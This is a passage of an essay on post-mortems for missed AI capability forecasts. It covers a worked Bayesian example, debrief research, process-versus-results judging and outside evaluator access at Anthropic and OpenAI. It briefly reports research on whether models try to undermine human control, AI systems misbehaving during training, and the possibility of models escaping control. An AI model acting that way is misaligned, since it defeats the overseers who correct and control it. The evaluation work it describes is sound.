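7. Look up the forecaster's track record and allow for correlation between misses. If the forecaster already used the record in making the forecast, don't count it again.
8. Replace the inputs with their actual values, one at a time. The remaining error is what the model's structure or luck has to explain.
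9. Ask one person to write the case for luck and another to write the case for a flaw, since a single author tends to stop looking once one story fits. Also ask a colleague who hasn't heard the result to read the original record and say what probabilities it supported. Hindsight can't bias that colleague.
10. Give each explanation a probability. The evidence will rarely be strong enough for a verdict, and the next forecast can use the probabilities directly.
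11. Decide what to change, in proportion to those probabilities and to the cost of the change.
12. Register a new forecast that would show the change to be wrong. Without one, a bad repair can survive for years.

The AI Futures Project came close to the last step in February 2026. After finding that progress was slower than in AI 2027, it listed the measures it would watch next and what the scenario implied for them. For example, the time horizon at 80% success would reach about three working weeks by the end of 2026 on a central trajectory at the scenario's pace. The project also warned that these measures would probably not be enough to tell by then whether AI would take off in 2027.

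### A worked case

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory forecasts in January how its next model will do in a simulated cyberattack with 200 steps. Its current model completes 28 steps on average. The laboratory plans to double its training computing power twice by June, and each past doubling has added about 6 steps. If that pace holds, the median forecast is 40 steps. The main rival explanation is that new training methods have sped up progress and will add another 15 steps, which raises the median to 55.

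Both models are bell curves with a standard deviation of 10 steps. Uncertainty about computing power contributes 6 steps and everything else contributes 8, which combine to √(6² + 8²) = 10. The forecasters give the steady pace an 85% chance and the faster pace 10%. They keep the last 5% for something they haven't thought of, and spread it evenly over scores from 0 to 100. The combined forecast has a median of 41 and a 90% interval from 23 to 63. Any result outside the interval will trigger a review.

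In June the testers report a score of 74. The reviewers find that the testers let the model run twice as long as the forecast specified. With the right time limit, the model scores 66, which is still a miss. The January forecast gave a score of 66 or more a 3.5% chance, and the steady-pace model alone gave it 0.5%.

Three of the team's 12 earlier outcomes fell outside their 90% intervals, compared with the 1.2 expected from a calibrated team. If the misses were independent, a calibrated team would have three or more 11% of the time. But two of the three came from the same model on similar tests, so they may not be independent. The team had also already considered this record in January when it gave the faster pace a 10% probability, so the reviewers don't count it again.

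Next, the reviewers replace the forecast inputs with the actual values. The laboratory doubled its computing power three times instead of two, which raises the two medians to 46 and 61. The standard deviation falls to 8 because computing power is no longer uncertain. Management decided on the third doubling only in March, so the reviewers treat this part of the error as bad luck.

They then update the January probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the height of each curve at 66.

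| Explanation | Probability in January | Corrected median | Height of curve at 66 | Probability after the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 85% | 46 | 0.0022 | 29% |
| Faster pace | 10% | 61 | 0.0410 | 63% |
| Something else | 5% | none | 0.0100 | 8% |

The 63% is the chance that progress has sped up, not the chance that the forecast was flawed. The team gave a faster pace a 10% chance, and the forecast was flawed only if the evidence available in January supported a higher figure.

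The reviewer arguing for luck points out that the new training methods had been tried on only one small model by January. The reviewer arguing for a flaw replies that this model had beaten the trend by a wide margin. A colleague who hasn't heard the result reads the January file and thinks it supported a 30% chance of a faster pace. Setting the June result aside, the reviewers give a 20% chance that 30% was the right figure and an 80% chance that 10% was.

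If the team had put 30% on the faster pace instead of 10%, taking the extra 20 points from the steady pace, its forecast would have made a score of 66 about 2.2 times as likely. The chance that 10% was too low therefore rises from 20% to about 35%. The probability of a faster pace is now 63% if 10% was right and 86% if 30% was right. Weighting these by the chance that each starting figure was right gives 72% for the faster pace, with 22% for the steady pace and 6% for something else.

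Progress has probably sped up, but the forecasters probably did nothing wrong. The reviewers keep the basic method and make two easy changes. Testers will have to state the time limit with every score, and two people will separately assign probabilities to rival models, then compare their estimates.

The laboratory plans two more doublings by December. Starting from 66, the steady pace gives a median of 78 and the faster pace gives 93, each with the original standard deviation of 10. With the new probabilities, the combined forecast has a median of 90 and a 90% interval from 68 to 111. The January probabilities would have given a median of 80, and adding the full last error of 25 steps to that would have given 105.

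This is a partial update. Atanasov et al. (2020) found that forecasters who made frequent, small revisions were more accurate, but a surprise this large justifies a bigger revision than usual.

Finally, the team writes down which results would count against the change. A score of 75 in December would lower the probability of a faster pace from 72% to 38%, and a score of 95 would raise it to 91%.

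### Evidence from debriefs

Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure, but researchers have studied reviews of other kinds of work. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples covering 2,136 people and teams. It counted a review as a debrief only if participants took an active part, discussed specific events, used more than one source of information, and aimed to learn rather than to judge or punish.

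Debriefs improved performance by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. The average participant who had a debrief did better than about 75% of the comparison group, instead of 50%. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli call this a 25% improvement, but it is a change in rank. Excluding three unusually large results lowers the 75% to 71%, which is still a large benefit from sessions that lasted 18 minutes on average.

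The evidence is weaker than it looks from the average. Many of the studies didn't assign people to debriefs at random. Forty of the 46 samples came from simulations, although the six from real work showed a similar benefit. Debriefs with a facilitator seemed to work about three times as well as those without, but only two samples had no facilitator.

*Within-team debriefing vs. instructor-led debriefing for simulation-based education* (Boet, Bould and colleagues, 2013) reports a small trial in which 40 operating-room teams went through a simulated crisis before and after a debrief. Teams that ran their own debrief improved about as much as teams whose debrief was led by an instructor. Both groups might have improved just from practice, so the trial is better evidence about who should lead a debrief than about whether debriefs work.

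*The Effectiveness of Teamwork Training on Teamwork Behaviors and Team Performance* (McEwan, Ruissen and colleagues, 2017) pooled results from 72 interventions that had control groups, but the interventions covered teamwork training in general, so the pooled results can't isolate the effect of debriefs.

The debrief studies are good evidence that structured reviews help people with tasks they repeat, but weak evidence that reviews improve forecasts of rare events. A surgical team that reviews a simulated crisis can face a similar one the same afternoon and see whether its changes helped. A forecaster who missed a sudden jump in AI ability may wait years for another, and it will probably have a different cause.

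### Judging forecasters by process or by results

A large experiment tested forecasters directly during the 2014–15 season of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, an American agency that funds intelligence research. Over ten months, participants could answer 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June.

The researchers randomly assigned forecasters to three groups. They judged the first group only by the accuracy of its forecasts. They judged the second only by its process, using measures such as how often people updated their forecasts and how useful other forecasters found their written reasons. They told this group that bad luck on a question would not hurt its score. The third group's score weighted accuracy and process equally.

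The researchers measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, the sum of squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. On yes-or-no questions, it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

| What the researchers judged | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Results | 0.28 |
| Results and process | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |

The gap between the results and process groups widened over the season, but it was much smaller for individual forecasters, at about 0.02. The process group did write more persuasive explanations. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading one, compared with 8.2% for the results group's explanations, but those changes were no more likely to be improvements.

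Feedback may explain part of the difference. The results group received accuracy scores about three times a month. The process group learned how questions had turned out, but saw a detailed breakdown of its accuracy only at the end of the season.

The forecasters had more than a hundred questions over which their luck could even out, so these results don't necessarily favour judging a forecaster by every miss. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Tetlock, found that accountability generally did not improve judgement on tasks whose outcomes depend heavily on chance, and sometimes made it worse. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites earlier experiments in which accountability did improve calibration, so the effect seems to depend on the task.

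A laboratory could judge its forecasters by their results over many routine forecasts, and by their process after a rare, large miss. It can create the routine forecasts itself. A team that predicts 20 test scores a month will have 240 results to learn from in a year, even if many are correlated.

### Reviewers, blame and publication

Laboratories have more at stake than most forecasters and keep more of the evidence private, so they need extra safeguards, such as a reviewer who did not make the forecast. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in a staff survey it partly relied on, and that the survey was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the risk.

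METR still agreed with the conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. But it said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. An employee who already believed the conclusion might not have checked the argument as closely.

Staff also need to be able to report mistakes without being punished. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli cite research in which people who feared punishment were more defensive and shared less information. AHRQ's *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, a guide from the American government's healthcare research agency, likewise advises teams not to blame individuals and to discuss what went well. A forecaster who expects a reprimand for every miss can easily avoid one by publishing intervals so wide that they are useless. Staff should be protected when they make honest errors, but not when they alter a forecast after the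 result.

Publishing hits as well as misses lets outsiders check for selective reporting. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, publishes a verdict and a justification for each of its predictions and never edits the original wording. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of the partial verdicts, which made up half of the latest ten.

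The predictions carry no probabilities, so we can't tell from the record whether the forecasters are calibrated. A 48% hit rate would be poor if they were 80% sure of each prediction, but excellent if they gave each a one in five chance. A laboratory should publish its probabilities along with its verdicts.

### Access for outside evaluators

Even an honest internal review may not convince outsiders. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would receive employee-like access. Anthropic wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but says it can't publish all the relevant information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

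Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that the team has six members, with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

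Anthropic had broader rights over METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and could redact any non-public information. It said it redacted heavily to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

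OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside groups in November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control of AI. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

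Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot that includes at least one model used only inside OpenAI. Transluce can't publish results about such models, but its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Critics told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that few could speak freely to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that this kind of assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

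The assessment's scope is already in dispute. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in early December Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, another safety group, warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

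These programmes are mainly about whether models behave safely, but their terms would also affect a forecast post-mortem. An unexpected ability usually appears first in a model that only the laboratory can use. Under Transluce's terms, outsiders could investigate that model but could not tell the public what they found.

A laboratory could avoid part of this problem by giving evaluators a dated copy of its forecasts before each training run. The forecasts would reveal much less than the training methods would, and the evaluators could later confirm that nobody had changed them.

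### Acting before the diagnosis is finished

A careful review can take months, and a capability that has arrived early may become dangerous before the review is finished. Suppose the laboratory in the worked case wants stricter security in place before any model completes 90 steps of the simulated attack. The December model's chance of reaching 90 steps is 19% under the January probabilities and 51% under the revised ones.

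Suppose also that bringing the security work forward costs $10 million and being late would cause an expected loss of $30 million. Acting early is worthwhile if the chance of reaching 90 steps exceeds 10/30, or 33%. The laboratory should therefore start work now, even without knowing why the model did so well, unless it expects the rest of the review to reduce the probability of a faster pace from 72% to below about 40%.

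The obvious objection is that this makes every surprise expensive. A laboratory that makes 20 calibrated forecasts a year should expect one result above its 90% interval by chance. If each one triggered the same response, the laboratory would spend $10 million a year on false alarms. Its forecasters would also have a reason to predict higher scores than they expected, so that fewer results counted as surprises. Staff might also stop taking the alarms seriously.

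This is a good argument against reacting automatically to every miss. But the calculation above depends on the chance of reaching a dangerous level, so it would not justify any spending after a surprise on a test far below that level. The laboratory can also begin with measures that are easy to reverse. For example, it could restrict the new model to certain employees for two months, and let the restriction lapse unless the review supports it. The objection is much stronger against measures that are hard to undo, such as cancelling a training run.

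Some precautions will still prove unnecessary, and critics will say so. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, describe how critics blame intelligence agencies both for false alarms and for threats they failed to predict. They call this "accountability ping-pong" and recommend that the opposing sides agree on measures of performance. A laboratory could similarly decide in advance how many unnecessary precautions it will accept for each one that is needed.

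Companies already act before they have a full diagnosis. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026), Cotra noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training after AI systems misbehaved. Yet there were no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to escape human control. She objected to keeping the evidence secret, because outsiders can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on a company's private judgement. A company that acts early should therefore publish the probability and the potential losses behind its decision, so that others can judge whether the response was proportionate.

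### What safety frameworks cover

AI companies' safety frameworks commit them to precautions as models become more capable, and mostly rely on thresholds. A threshold lets a company act without explaining a surprise, but someone still has to decide whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

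Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators. If Anthropic had published a distribution, readers could have seen how close the estimate was to two.

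A threshold also doesn't require anyone to forecast when a model will cross it. Under an early warning threshold of 60 steps, the laboratory in the worked case would have had to act in June, when its model scored 66. The January forecast had already put the chance of a score of 60 or more at 7%, which might have been enough to justify preparing the cheaper measures five months earlier.
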